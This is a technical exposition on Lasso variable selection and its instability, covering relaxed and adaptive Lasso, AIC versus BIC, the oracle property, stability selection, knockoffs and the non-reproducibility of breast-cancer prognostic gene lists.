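The sum in the irrepresentable condition can be used to estimate roughly how many false selections to expect. When computed from sample correlations, the sum is no longer exactly zero. In this design, it varies across the 800 irrelevant predictors with a standard deviation of about 0.5, and it exceeds 1 in absolute value for about 4.4% of them, or 35. If those 35 are selected along with the 200 true predictors, 15% of the selections are false, the same as the simulated average. Stronger effects do not help because this calculation depends on neither λ nor the size of the effects.

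Su and colleagues proved that if the share of predictors that are relevant stays fixed as n and p grow, no choice of λ can make both the share of selected predictors that are irrelevant and the share of relevant predictors that are missed arbitrarily small. This holds with or without noise. It is consistent with the theorems that guarantee support recovery, because those assume that the share of relevant predictors shrinks towards zero.

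The problem is milder but persists when few predictors are relevant. In simulations with 250 observations and 1,000 predictors, 18 predictors were relevant, each with a coefficient 9.3 times the noise's standard deviation. By the time the Lasso had found all 18, an average of 13.4% of its selections were false. Without noise, the average fell to 1.7%, and in a quarter of runs no λ gave the true set.

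Methods that penalise the number of variables, rather than the size of their coefficients, can avoid shrinkage noise. Su and colleagues proved that such a method can separate relevant from irrelevant predictors perfectly in the limit of very strong effects. But finding its exact solution may require searching a set of models that grows exponentially with the number of predictors.

### Heavier penalties and second steps

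The simplest remedy is to use a larger λ than the one that predicts best. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that this gives the correct set with probability approaching 1, under assumptions that include a version of the irrepresentable condition. They wanted to find which variables in a network are directly linked, and proposed a formula for λ that limits the chance of joining separate parts of the network. In a simulated network of 1,000 variables with 600 observations, their method found 1,109 of the 1,747 true links and only two false ones.

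The method selected only two false links, but it missed more than a third of the true ones. With these settings, the penalty shrinks the coefficient of an uncorrelated predictor by about 0.22, and the true partial correlations in the network were only 0.245.

One can also keep the λ that predicts well and then delete the small coefficients, as Meinshausen and Yu suggested. Leng and colleagues note that this selects the true set in large samples if the cut-off shrinks more slowly than the errors in the coefficients. Descloux and Sardy (2018), in *Model selection with Lasso-Zero*, also delete small coefficients, but first fit the data exactly, adding columns of random numbers to absorb some of the noise. They set the cut-off to control selection rather than to predict well, so that if no predictor mattered, the method would return an empty list with a chosen probability.

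The ordinary Lasso uses γ both to select variables and to shrink their coefficients, while the relaxed Lasso uses a separate tuning number for each. Meinshausen proposed it in *Relaxed Lasso* (2007), after noting that the ordinary Lasso selects many noise variables when tuned by cross-validation. In the example with true coefficients (10, 0, 0), setting γ = 1.5 would select only the first variable. Refitting it without shrinkage would give a coefficient of 10.5 and a squared error of 0.25, half the lowest error the ordinary Lasso could achieve.

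If the predictors are uncorrelated and the relevant coefficients are all larger than m, the best relaxed Lasso for prediction always selects the true set. Including a noise variable can no longer improve prediction by reducing the shrinkage of the other coefficients. This again assumes tuning with knowledge of the true coefficients. Cross-validation relies on noisy outcomes, and a noise variable can reduce the measured error by chance, so tuning this way will still select some noise variables.

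The adaptive Lasso, which Zou (2006) proposed in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*, gives each coefficient its own penalty. In the simplest version the penalty is λ Σ|bⱼ|/|zⱼ|, so variables with large least-squares coefficients get a light penalty and those with small ones get a heavy penalty. For uncorrelated predictors, Pötscher and Schneider (2008), in *On the Distribution of the Adaptive LASSO Estimator*, write the solution as

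bⱼ = zⱼ − μ²/zⱼ if |zⱼ| > μ, and 0 otherwise

where μ is the cut-off. With μ = 1.5 in the same example, the coefficients are (10.29, 0, 0) and the squared error is 0.08. The adaptive Lasso takes only 0.21 off the large coefficient, whereas the Lasso with the same cut-off takes off 1.5.

Zou tested the adaptive Lasso on a design that violates the irrepresentable condition. The ordinary Lasso's path contained the true model in about half of the simulations, and more data and less noise did not raise that share. The adaptive Lasso's path contained it in 67% of simulations with a sample of 60, 91% with 120, and 100% with 300, with the noise also falling as the sample grew.

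Its effect on prediction depends on the strength of the signal. Zou reused the true coefficients from Tibshirani's first simulation, (3, 1.5, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0). These are the median excess prediction errors, divided by the noise variance:

| n | Noise standard deviation | Lasso | Adaptive Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.414 | 0.261 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.395 | 0.369 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.275 | 0.336 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.103 | 0.073 |
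| 60 | 3 | 0.102 | 0.094 |
| 60 | 6 | 0.107 | 0.117 |

With 60 observations and the two lower noise levels, the adaptive Lasso typically selected one irrelevant variable and the Lasso selected two. At the highest noise level, the Lasso predicted better than the adaptive Lasso at both sample sizes, although the gap at n = 60 is within the simulation's margin of error. A noisy least-squares fit gives the adaptive Lasso unreliable weights, which can heavily penalize a relevant variable that happens to have a small estimate.

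### The conflict between AIC and BIC

The older Akaike information criterion (AIC) and Bayesian information criterion (BIC) show why every remedy has a drawback. Each scores a model by how badly it fits plus a penalty for every variable, which is 2 for AIC and log n for BIC. If the noise variance σ² is known, the fit term is RSS/σ², and removing an uncorrelated predictor raises it by the square of that predictor's coefficient measured in standard errors. AIC therefore keeps a predictor whose coefficient exceeds √2 standard errors, and BIC keeps one whose coefficient exceeds √(log n) standard errors.

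The last column below gives the expected squared error of the coefficient for the least favourable true value, relative to always keeping the predictor:

| Criterion | Cut-off in standard errors | Chance of keeping an irrelevant predictor | Worst relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC, any n | 1.41 | 16% | 1.7 |
| BIC, n = 100 | 2.15 | 3.2% | 2.8 |
| BIC, n = 10,000 | 3.03 | 0.24% | 5.2 |
| BIC, n = 1,000,000 | 3.72 | 0.02% | 7.7 |

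BIC eventually excludes irrelevant predictors because its cut-off rises as the sample grows. The rising cut-off also makes it drop real effects of two or three standard errors, which are well worth including for prediction. AIC limits the resulting loss of predictive accuracy, but it keeps selecting some irrelevant predictors however large the sample.

Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, showed that no criterion can have both advantages, even if its penalty depends on the data. As *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) summarises the result, no selection procedure can both find the true model with a probability approaching 1 and have a worst-case error that falls at the best possible rate. The 2012 paper proposes an index to help analysts decide which of the two criteria suits their data. This may work well in clear cases, but Yang's theorem also covers data-driven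 choices, so the index must fail in some borderline cases.

### The oracle property

Zou proved that a suitably tuned adaptive Lasso has the "oracle property". In large samples it selects the true set and estimates the non-zero coefficients as accurately as if that set were known in advance. The guarantee holds for fixed true coefficients as n grows, so it does not rule out the conflict when coefficients are small relative to the sample size at hand.

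Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, call the oracle property highly misleading. They compare it with an estimator of a mean that Hodges devised more than fifty years earlier, which equals the sample average if that average exceeds n^(−1/4) in absolute value and zero otherwise. As n grows, this estimator becomes as good as the sample average for any fixed true mean, and much better if the true mean is zero. But if n is 10,000, the noise variance is 1 and the true mean is 0.05, the cut-off is 0.1 and the standard error of the sample average is 0.01, so the estimator is almost always zero. Its squared error is then 0.0025, which is 25 times that of the sample average.

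Every method that reliably sets irrelevant coefficients to zero has a worst-case squared error that grows without limit relative to that of least squares as the sample size n increases. Suppose all the true coefficients are zero, so that the method returns all zeros with a probability approaching 1. If one coefficient is instead s/√n, for some fixed s, the effect is so small that the data look much the same, and the method still returns all zeros with a probability approaching 1. Its squared error is then s²/n. The error of least squares is also proportional to 1/n but doesn't grow with s, so the ratio between the two can be made arbitrarily large by choosing a large enough s.

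Pötscher and Schneider showed that, with uncorrelated predictors, an adaptive Lasso tuned to guarantee correct selection in large samples entirely misses effects of the order of 1/√n. Its worst-case error also falls more slowly than that of least squares. With a lighter penalty, the error falls at the usual rate, but the adaptive Lasso continues to select some irrelevant variables.

Leeb and Pötscher measured this loss of accuracy for SCAD, another method with the oracle property, whose penalty levels off so that it doesn't shrink large coefficients. They started with Tibshirani's coefficients and gradually increased the five that were zero. At the original values, SCAD was clearly better than least squares. In the worst case they found, SCAD's error was about twice that of least squares when there were 60 observations and about three times when there were 960. When they relaxed the tuning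 so that it no longer guaranteed correct selection, the worst-case error was still about twice that of least squares, but the ratio stopped growing with the sample size.

They do not object to shrinkage and expect it to help when there are many predictors relative to the sample size. Their simulations also show that SCAD does well when every true coefficient is either very close to zero or large compared with its standard error. It does badly when some coefficients are in between, where it is hard to tell from the data whether they are zero.

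## Breast-cancer prognosis: many gene lists with similar accuracy

Effects of this in-between size are common in breast cancer, where many genes are moderately associated with the course of the disease but none very strongly. The best-known list of such genes is the 70-gene signature, which a team at the Netherlands Cancer Institute and its partners published in 2002. At the time, chemotherapy or hormone therapy cut the risk of distant metastases by about a third, but 70 to 80% of the patients who received it would have survived without it. The team wanted to identify young patients with no tumour cells in their lymph nodes who were likely to develop metastases soon, so that doctors could decide whom to treat.

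Rather than use the Lasso, the team ranked about 5,000 genes by how strongly each gene's activity in the tumour correlated with outcome in 78 patients, then built a classifier from the top 70. In *A gene expression signature as a predictor of survival in breast cancer* (2002), van de Vijver, He and colleagues applied the signature to 295 patients. Ten-year survival was 54.6% among the 180 patients with the poor-prognosis pattern and 94.5% among the other 115. The signature later became a commercial test.

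Other groups found gene lists that also predicted survival, but the lists had little in common. One list of 456 genes shared only 17 with a 231-gene list from the 2002 study, and only two with a third list of 128 genes. The groups had used different patients, laboratory methods and analyses, any of which might explain the disagreement. In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005) ruled out these explanations by applying a single method to a single data set.

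### Rival lists from the same patients

Ein-Dor and colleagues used the 2002 data on 96 patients and 5,852 genes. They ranked the genes on 77 of the original 78 training patients and built one classifier from the top 70, another from the genes ranked 71 to 140, and so on. Seven of the lower-ranked sets, including the genes ranked 701 to 770, predicted outcomes as well as the top 70 did.

They then repeated the exercise with 1,000 random splits of the patients into 77 for training and 19 for testing. In more than 70% of the splits, at least one lower-ranked set matched or beat the top 70. A test set of 19 is too small to distinguish classifiers of similar accuracy (at a true error rate of 30%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points), so some of these results are probably due to chance. But an analyst with 96 patients would have had no better way to choose between the sets.

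The top 70 genes also changed depending on which patients were in the training set. Any two training sets of 77 had at least 58 patients in common, yet their lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. When Ein-Dor and colleagues drew the training sets with replacement, to imitate independent samples, the overlap fell to 12.2 genes. Lists from new patients would probably overlap even less, because all of these lists came from the same 96 people.

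The gene lists differ because many genes have similar correlations with outcome. Ein-Dor and colleagues found 1,234 genes related to outcome, at an expected false-discovery rate of 10%. The strongest had correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, and with 77 patients each estimate had a standard deviation of about 0.1. If two genes have true correlations of 0.40 and 0.35 and independent errors of this size, the weaker gene ranks higher in about 36% of samples.

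As sample size grows, the predictions of different gene signatures come to agree much sooner than their gene lists do. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled eight data sets to get 1,372 breast-cancer samples and derived signatures from subsets of various sizes. With 300 samples, different signatures agreed on up to 94.6% of predicted outcomes. The overlap between their gene lists rose steadily with sample size but still averaged only 16.6% with 600 samples.

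### Random genes also predict survival

A list of genes may predict survival even if nobody chose the genes for that purpose. In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) first tested three signatures unrelated to cancer. One came from the blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal, one from skin cells at different places on the body, and one from the brains of mice that had lost fights. All three were significantly associated with survival among the 295 Dutch patients.

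They then collected 47 published breast-cancer signatures and compared each with 1,000 random sets of the same number of genes. For each set, they summarised the genes by their first principal component (the weighted sum that varies most across patients), split the patients at its median and compared survival in the two halves. Only 18 of the 47 signatures did better than 95% of their random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes were significantly associated with survival at the usual 5% level.

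Venet and colleagues traced most of this to proliferation, the rate at which tumour cells divide. They built an index from the 131 genes whose activity most closely followed a standard marker of cell division in normal tissues. In the Dutch tumours, 58% of all measured genes were correlated with this index, which also explains why large random sets do so well. If each gene had a correlation of only 0.3 with proliferation and the genes were otherwise unrelated, the average of 100 of them would correlate with proliferation at about 0.95.

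When they removed the part of each gene's expression that the index could predict, most of the association between the published signatures and survival disappeared. As a check, they shuffled the index among patients before making the same adjustment, and the association remained. Deleting the known cell-division genes from a signature did not remove the proliferation signal, because many other genes carry it too.

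*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, which defends a signature of its own, raises several objections.

 

That paper points out that the three unrelated signatures had hazard ratios of only 1.8 to 2.4, so the death rate in one half of the patients was about twice that in the other. It adds that the test accepted an association in either direction, and that a signature with a real biological basis should predict outcomes in several groups of patients. The first objection has some merit, since the published signatures had a median hazard ratio of 3.8 in the same patients. On the last point, Venet and colleagues did repeat the main comparison in a second group of nearly 400 patients, where only about 30% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random sets.

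Lists with few genes in common may still reflect the same biology. *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* compared the 70-gene signature with one derived from wound healing. The signatures had two genes in common, but both were enriched for the same 142 gene groups from the cancer literature. A shared proliferation signal could produce much of this agreement, so the agreement does not show that either list contains the genes that drive the disease.

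### Four genes out of 70

Schemet, Groll and Friedrich-Welz (2026), in *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection*, examined what happens when the Lasso shortens the list further. Their data covered 144 patients, of whom 48 developed metastases or died, and the candidate predictors were the 70 genes of the signature. Since many patients had no such event during follow-up, they used a Cox model, in which the rate of events at time t is

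h(t) = h₀(t) exp(β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ)

where h₀(t) is the rate for a patient with average values of all the predictors. The Lasso penalty works as in linear regression, with a measure of fit for survival data in place of RSS. At the λ that cross-validation chose, the Lasso selected four genes: PRC1, IGFBP5.1, ZNF533 and QSCN6L1. Schemet and colleagues then refitted the model with these four and no penalty. The coefficient of PRC1 was 0.58, so a patient one standard deviation above average on this gene had an event rate about 78% higher, other things equal.

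To test the selection, they kept the patients' gene measurements, simulated new survival times from the fitted four-gene model 500 times, and ran the Lasso on each simulated sample with the same λ. The Lasso selected exactly the same four genes in only three of the 500 bootstrap samples (0.6%). It selected PRC1 in 78.4% of them and QSCN6L1 in 48.6%. When they also repeated the cross-validation in each sample, the Lasso never selected exactly those four genes, and it selected 9.2 genes on average.

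The simulated survival times came from a model with exactly these four genes. The 0.6% therefore means that even if the four-gene model were correct, a Lasso with this λ would almost never recover it from 144 patients.

A set of genes can be very unstable even when each gene in it is fairly stable, so a low figure for the whole set is weak evidence that any one gene is unstable. To reproduce the exact set, the Lasso must select all four genes and none of the other 66. Based on the four genes' selection rates, which were highest for PRC1 and lowest for QSCN6L1, all four would be selected together in 9 to 23% of samples if they entered independently. The Lasso selected 5.9 genes on average, so usually at least three came from the other 66, and the chance that none did is about 3 to 5%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.2 to 1.1%, which is consistent with the observed 0.6%.

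Near-duplicates account for some of the changes. IGFBP5.1 correlates at 0.978 with another candidate, IGFBP5, and the names suggest two measurements of the same gene. Swapping one for the other makes little biological difference to a list. PRC1 correlates at 0.83 with NUSAP1 and 0.82 with CENPA. All three genes take part in cell division, so the stability of PRC1 may reflect proliferation in general more than anything specific to PRC1.

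### Confidence intervals that ignore selection

Analysts often select variables with the Lasso, refit the model without a penalty and report the usual confidence intervals. Those intervals are valid for variables chosen in advance, but after selection they contain the true effect less often than their stated confidence level, because a variable is more likely to enter the model in a sample that exaggerates its effect.

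Suppose an irrelevant predictor, uncorrelated with the others, enters the model if its least-squares coefficient exceeds 1.41 standard errors, the AIC cut-off. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it contains the true value of zero only if the coefficient is between 1.41 and 1.645 standard errors. This is true in 36% of the samples in which the predictor enters. With a cut-off of 1.95, as in the earlier example with 1,000 predictors, it is never true, so the intervals for all of the roughly 51 irrelevant predictors in that model would exclude zero.

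Schemet and colleagues measured the problem in simulations with 10 to 50 predictors and 75 to 600 observations. They used 32 settings with 900 data sets each, and counted how often nominal 90% intervals for the selected variables contained the true coefficients:

| Method | Average coverage | Settings with coverage below 80% | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual intervals after refitting | 68.0% | 29 of 32 | 0.344 |
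| Bootstrap, same variables every time | 72.1% | 28 of 32 | 0.372 |
| Bootstrap, Lasso repeated with the same λ | 86.6% | 0 of 32 | 0.428 |
| Bootstrap, Lasso and cross-validation repeated | 88.8% | 1 of 32 | 0.492 |

Repeating the selection in each bootstrap sample widened the intervals and brought average coverage close to 90%, but coverage varied. With 50 uncorrelated predictors, as the number of observations increased from 75 to 600, the average number of irrelevant variables in the model rose from 6.4 to 11.1, and this method's coverage for those variables fell from 94% to 77%. Schemet and colleagues have no proof that the method works in general and present it as an empirical improvement.

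Leaving relevant variables out of the refitted model changes what its coefficients mean, but this explains little of why the usual intervals fail. In one of their examples, omitting a correlated predictor moves a coefficient from 0.8 to 0.947. Yet when they scored the intervals against the reduced model's coefficients instead, average coverage changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

In the breast-cancer data, repeating the selection changes the conclusion for two of the four genes:

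| Gene | Coefficient | Usual 90% interval | Interval with selection repeated, same λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRC1 | 0.58 | 0.27 to 0.89 | 0.13 to 1.03 |
| IGFBP5.1 | 0.32 | 0.12 to 0.52 | −0.09 to 0.72 |
| ZNF533 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.01 | −0.64 to 0.07 |
| QSCN6L1 | 0.20 | −0.05 to 0.45 | −0.03 to 0.43 |

The interval for QSCN6L1, the least stable gene, became slightly narrower. The method records a coefficient of zero whenever the Lasso drops a gene, and many zeros can reduce the spread when the estimate is already close to zero. A narrow interval from this method therefore doesn't always indicate certainty.

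The simplest of the other ways to allow for selection is to select variables on half of the patients and compute the intervals on the other half, but with 48 events this leaves only about 24 for each step. Selective inference uses all the data and calculates probabilities only over samples that would have led to the same selection. In the example with a cut-off of 1.41, a coefficient of two standard errors has an ordinary p-value of 0.046, but the p-value is 0.29 given that the predictor had to pass the cut-off. The debiased Lasso corrects each coefficient for shrinkage and gives an interval for every coefficient in the full model, including those of variables the Lasso did not select, but its theory requires the true set of predictors to be small.

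### Stability selection

Schemet and colleagues used selection frequencies to describe a model after fitting it. Meinshausen and Bühlmann had proposed in 2010 to use such frequencies to choose the variables in the first place. Their method, stability selection, has four steps:

1. Draw a random half of the observations, without replacement.
2. Run the Lasso on this half and record the selected set.
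3. Repeat this many times, typically 100, and calculate how often the Lasso selects each variable.
4. Keep the variables whose selection frequency reaches a threshold π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

If the Lasso selects q of the p variables on average in each half, the expected number of irrelevant variables in the final list is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)p)

The proof uses pairs of halves with no observations in common. If every irrelevant variable is equally likely to be selected and the Lasso does at least as well as random guessing, an irrelevant variable has a chance of at most q/p of being selected in one half. The two halves are independent, so its chance of being selected in both is at most (q/p)². A variable with an overall selection frequency of π must be selected in both halves of a pair at least 2π − 1 of the time, which is at least half of the time when π is 0.75. The chance that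 an irrelevant variable does this is at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1), and summing over at most p such variables gives the bound.

With 70 genes, a threshold of 0.75 and five genes selected per half, the bound is 0.7 false selections. With ten genes per half it rises to 2.9, so the analyst has to use a heavy penalty to keep the number selected small.

The assumption that all irrelevant variables are equally likely to be selected is doubtful for genes, because a near-copy of a relevant gene is much more likely to be selected than an unrelated one. Shah and Samworth removed this assumption in 2013, but their bound limits the number of selected variables that had a low chance of being selected in any one half, not the number of irrelevant ones. An irrelevant near-copy may have a high chance, in which case the bound does not cover it.

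### How near-copies split the vote

Stability selection can also discard relevant variables. Suppose two near-identical genes carry an important signal and the Lasso selects exactly one of them in every half-sample. Each is selected about 50% of the time, so neither reaches a 60% threshold. A weaker gene with no substitute might reach 70% and stay on the list. Liu and Zhang describe this as a basic conflict between a rule that keeps frequently selected variables and a method that picks at random among substitutes. Faletto and Bien proved that stability selection can miss every measurement of an important hidden factor in this way, and then predict worse than a single Lasso fit.

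Faletto and Bien's remedy, cluster stability selection, first groups highly correlated variables into clusters. It then counts how often the Lasso selects at least one member of each cluster, so two genes that are each selected 50% of the time can give their cluster a selection rate of 100%. For prediction, a weighted average of the members can represent the cluster, with more weight on those selected more often. The error bounds also apply to clusters. The result supports the claim that some gene in the cluster matters, but it does not identify which one.

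Replacing the Lasso with the Elastic net has a similar effect, because the Elastic net tends to select nearly identical predictors together, so each is selected nearly every time any of them is.

*A Stable Lasso* takes the opposite approach and aims to pick a single variable consistently from each correlated group. It first ranks the predictors using a method related to ridge regression that accounts for their correlations. The variable ranked r then gets a penalty of λ(1 − 1/r) per unit of coefficient, so the first variable has no penalty, the second has half the normal penalty and the tenth has 90% of it. The ranking breaks ties between near-copies the same way in every half-sample.

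The paper tests this on data with 100 observations and 1,000 predictors. The predictors fall into five correlated groups, each with one relevant variable. The stability score is about 0 for random selection and 1 for identical selections. The Stable Lasso had a median score of 0.75 and identified the relevant variables more accurately than the ordinary Lasso. A version of the adaptive Lasso was the most stable but very poor at finding the relevant variables, since a method can be stable by selecting the same wrong variables every time.

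The paper's gene example covers 60 mice and 22,575 genes. The best stability score was 0.054 for the ordinary Lasso and 0.85 for the Stable Lasso, which selected one gene in 100% of half-samples and another in 88%. But the Stable Lasso's penalty weights came from a ranking of the genes on all 60 mice, and every half-sample used the same weights. The top-ranked gene had no penalty, so its 100% frequency was guaranteed. Ranking on the full data also makes the halves dependent on each other, so the proof of the error bound no longer holds.

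### Knockoffs

Knockoffs, which Barber and Candès introduced in 2015, limit the false-discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant variables among those selected. The method compares every predictor with a fake copy to see whether the real one does better.

A knockoff must have the same correlations with the other predictors as the original does, and a shuffled copy would lose them. In the earlier three-variable example, the Lasso selected the irrelevant x₃ because it resembled a blend of x₁ and x₂. A shuffled copy of x₃ would lack this resemblance, so x₃ would easily beat its copy and look relevant. The full requirement is that swapping any predictor with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the predictors and knockoffs unchanged. The analyst must also create the knockoffs without using the outcome.

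The next step is to run the Lasso on all 2p variables and calculate, for each predictor,

Wⱼ = |coefficient of the predictor| − |coefficient of its knockoff|

For an irrelevant predictor, W is as likely to be negative as positive, because nothing distinguishes the predictor from its knockoff. The number of predictors with W at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant ones have W at or above t. The method selects all predictors with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

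(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t)

is no more than the target rate. If 12 genes have W above 0.3 and one has W below −0.3, the ratio is 2/12, or 17%, which would meet a target of 20%.

The guarantee holds for any sample size and without the irrepresentable condition, but it requires accurate knockoffs. The most general version assumes that the analyst knows the joint distribution of the predictors, but makes no assumption about how the outcome depends on them. For 70 genes, that distribution includes 2,415 pairwise correlations, which the analyst would have to estimate from 144 patients or from other data. The original version uses the observed predictor values instead, but it assumes a linear model with normal noise and, in its basic form, at least twice as many observations as predictors.

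Knockoffs have little power to detect relevant genes when two measurements are near-duplicates. The knockoff of IGFBP5.1 must have the same 0.978 correlation with IGFBP5 as IGFBP5.1 itself. If the two measurements are treated alike, each knockoff must therefore have a correlation of at least 0.956 with its original. The Lasso can then hardly distinguish them, so a relevant gene may not rank above its knockoff.

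Because of the 1 in the numerator, a target of 10% also requires the method to select either no genes or at least ten, so it could never return a four-gene panel.

### A useful test without the causes

These findings don't make the 70-gene signature a bad test. Ein-Dor and colleagues distinguish finding "master genes" that control metastasis from building prognostic tools. A tool needs enough genes related to survival for their individual errors to average out, and many different sets can provide that. Venet and colleagues likewise say that their results don't bear on whether a signature is clinically useful. If a panel measures proliferation accurately and proliferation predicts survival, the panel can help a doctor even if none of its genes causes the tumour to spread.

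The two uses require different evidence. For a clinical test, a fixed panel must predict well in new patients, as the 70-gene signature did among the 295. It does not matter whether another laboratory would have chosen the same genes. Bratsberg and colleagues attribute the genes' interchangeability to shared hidden factors, and they also recommend treating sparse models as practical prediction tools.

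The choice of genes matters a great deal for drug development. Ein-Dor and colleagues warn against treating the top 70 genes as the main candidates for new treatments, and list known cancer genes that ranked lower. EZH2, which makes tumours more aggressive, ranked 92nd, and NRAS ranked 260th. Even a gene near the top might only reflect how fast the tumour is growing, in which case blocking it might not slow the disease.

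The choice of signature can also change an individual patient's prognosis. In Kim's analysis, signatures from 300 samples gave the same prediction for at most 94.6% of patients, so at least one patient in 19 would have received a different prognosis if another signature had been used.

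## When the true coefficients are not sparse

Many different gene lists can predict breast-cancer survival about equally well if there is no short list of relevant genes to find. For example, suppose 1,000 predictors all measure the same latent factor f, each with its own independent error, and the outcome also depends on f:

xⱼ = f + eⱼ

y = f + ε

The factor, the errors and the noise all have variance 1, so each predictor has variance 2 and any two have a correlation of 0.5. If a model gives k of these predictors the same weight w, its prediction error is

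1 + (1 − kw)² + kw²

This is smallest at w = 1/(k + 1), where it equals 1 + 1/(k + 1). The best linear predictor uses all 1,000 variables with a weight of 1/1001 each. In the table, estimation error is the squared distance from those weights:

| Predictors used | Weight of each | Prediction error | Squared estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 1.167 | 0.14 |
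| 20 | 0.048 | 1.048 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 1.010 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 1.001 | 0 |

Dropping 980 of the 1,000 predictors raises the prediction error only from 1.001 to 1.048. There are about 3 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 predictors, and they all predict equally well. Two sets picked at random share no predictors about two thirds of the time, but even then their predictions have a correlation of 0.95.

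A 20-variable model predicts far better than a model that sets every coefficient to zero, but the squared distance from its coefficients to the best weights is about 45 times as large.

With unlimited data, the Lasso would select all 1,000 predictors or none, because they are interchangeable. It selects only some of them because the sample is limited. Bratsberg and colleagues note that the Lasso cannot select more variables than there are observations, so with 100 observations it wrongly sets at least 900 coefficients to zero.

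The absolute weights sum to 0.95 in the 20-variable model and 1.00 in the full model, so the Lasso penalty is nearly the same for both, but the Elastic net's squared penalty is much smaller for the full model.

### Many small weights with a bounded sum

Bratsberg and colleagues study a general version of this example, with m latent factors and p predictors:

y = β'f + ε

x = A'f + e

The matrix A describes how strongly each factor affects each predictor. The six-measurement example had this form with two factors. For genes, part of the motivation was a 2017 proposal that most disease risk comes from genes that have no direct role in the disease but act through a much smaller number of core genes.

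They make two assumptions about what happens as p grows. First, the variance of the measurement errors, in any direction, stays between two fixed positive limits, k and K, so no combination of predictors is free of error and no shared error comes to dominate. Second, every factor continues to affect a substantial share of the predictors, so new predictors keep adding information about all the factors.

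Under these assumptions the best linear predictor may use every variable, but the sum of its absolute coefficients stays bounded as p grows. With more predictors, each gets less weight, and the sum of the squared coefficients falls in proportion to 1/p. The sum of the absolute coefficients is at most √p times the square root of the sum of squares, so this bound does not grow with p. In the one-factor example the sum of the absolute coefficients is p/(p + 1), which is always below 1. In other cases it can be large if K is much larger than k.

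A good sparse predictor exists when the sum of the absolute coefficients is bounded. Greenshtein and Ritov (2004), in *Persistence in high-dimensional linear predictor selection and the virtue of overparametrization*, give a short proof, which they trace to earlier work. Suppose the absolute coefficients sum to τ and no variable has an average square above c². We draw k variables at random, with replacement, choosing each with probability proportional to its absolute coefficient. We give each draw a weight of τ/k, with the sign of the original coefficient. The resulting predictor equals the original on average, and its random variation adds at most c²τ²/k to the average prediction error. At least one sample must do as well as this average, so some predictor with at most k variables has an error within c²τ²/k of the original's.

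In the one-factor example with 20 draws, the upper bound on the added error is 0.1, and it does not depend on p. The best weights on 20 variables increase the error by 0.047.

The Lasso still has to find a good predictor from the data. The slow-rate bound derived earlier, 4λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, applies here. Because that sum is bounded, adding predictors weakens the guarantee only by increasing λ, which grows with the square root of log p. For the one-factor example with 10,000 observations, the bound on excess prediction error is 0.21 with 1,000 predictors and 0.24 with 10,000. With 100 observations and 1,000 predictors, the bound is 2.1, which is useless because a model with no predictors has an excess error of only 1.

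Bratsberg and colleagues state a stronger bound for p ≥ n and a well-chosen λ. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n, rises with the number of factors and falls slightly as predictors are added. But the proof appears to have a gap. To apply an earlier theorem about predictors of limited scale, it divides all the predictors by a number that grows like √p. The coefficients must grow by the same factor to keep the predictions unchanged, but the final bound uses their original sum. With the factor restored, the bound would rise like the cube root of p. The slow-rate bound does not have this problem, but it shows only that extra predictors do limited harm, and the evidence that they help comes from simulations.

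### Persistence

Greenshtein and Ritov asked when a method can predict well with many more variables (p) than observations (n). They call a method persistent if its prediction error approaches that of the best predictor in some class as n grows, even if p grows faster, for example like n². The class might contain all predictors whose coefficients have absolute values that sum to less than some limit.

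They proved that, under fairly general conditions, the Lasso is persistent if this limit grows more slowly than the fourth root of n/log n. For normally distributed data, they argue that the limit can grow almost as fast as the square root. In the latent-factor model the sum does not grow, so the best linear predictor eventually falls within the class. *Best subset selection, persistence in high-dimensional statistical learning and optimization* (Greenshtein, 2006) extended some of these results.

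Greenshtein and Ritov conclude that there is "asymptotically no harm" in using many more predictors than observations, and that "Occam's razor does not seem relevant for prediction." Their definition of persistence compares only prediction errors, a choice they made partly to avoid the problems that correlated predictors cause for estimation. A persistent Lasso can therefore select different variables in every sample and never come close to the best coefficients.

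### Adding informative variables and adding noise

Bratsberg and colleagues simulated data with three factors, 100 observations and between 5 and 10,000 predictors. Each factor affected a fifth of the predictors. They tried four patterns of measurement error, two of them with correlated errors, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

As the number of predictors, p, increased, the Lasso's prediction error fell and its estimation error rose. The prediction errors are relative to those of a model with no predictors, and they were calculated at the penalty that turned out to be best, which an analyst would not know. The improvement in prediction was not steady. The charts omit p = 100 because predictions are often much worse when the number of predictors equals the number of observations.

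They also checked whether the selected variables were essential. With 10,000 predictors, they fitted a cross-validated Lasso, deleted every variable it selected and fitted another to the rest. They repeated this until they had five lists that shared no variables. The average excess error on new observations was 0.152 for the first list, 0.165 for the second and 0.279 for the fifth. Some variables are more useful than others even in this dense model, but the first list was only slightly better than the second.

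When the same procedure was applied to the breast-cancer data, the Lasso's second list ranked patients slightly better than its first (0.675 versus 0.654), but its fourth list scored 0.521, close to guessing. The Elastic net's fifth list still scored 0.649, although its first list alone had used up 859 genes on average. Information about prognosis is evidently spread over very many genes, and the Lasso's short lists capture it poorly once the best genes have been removed.

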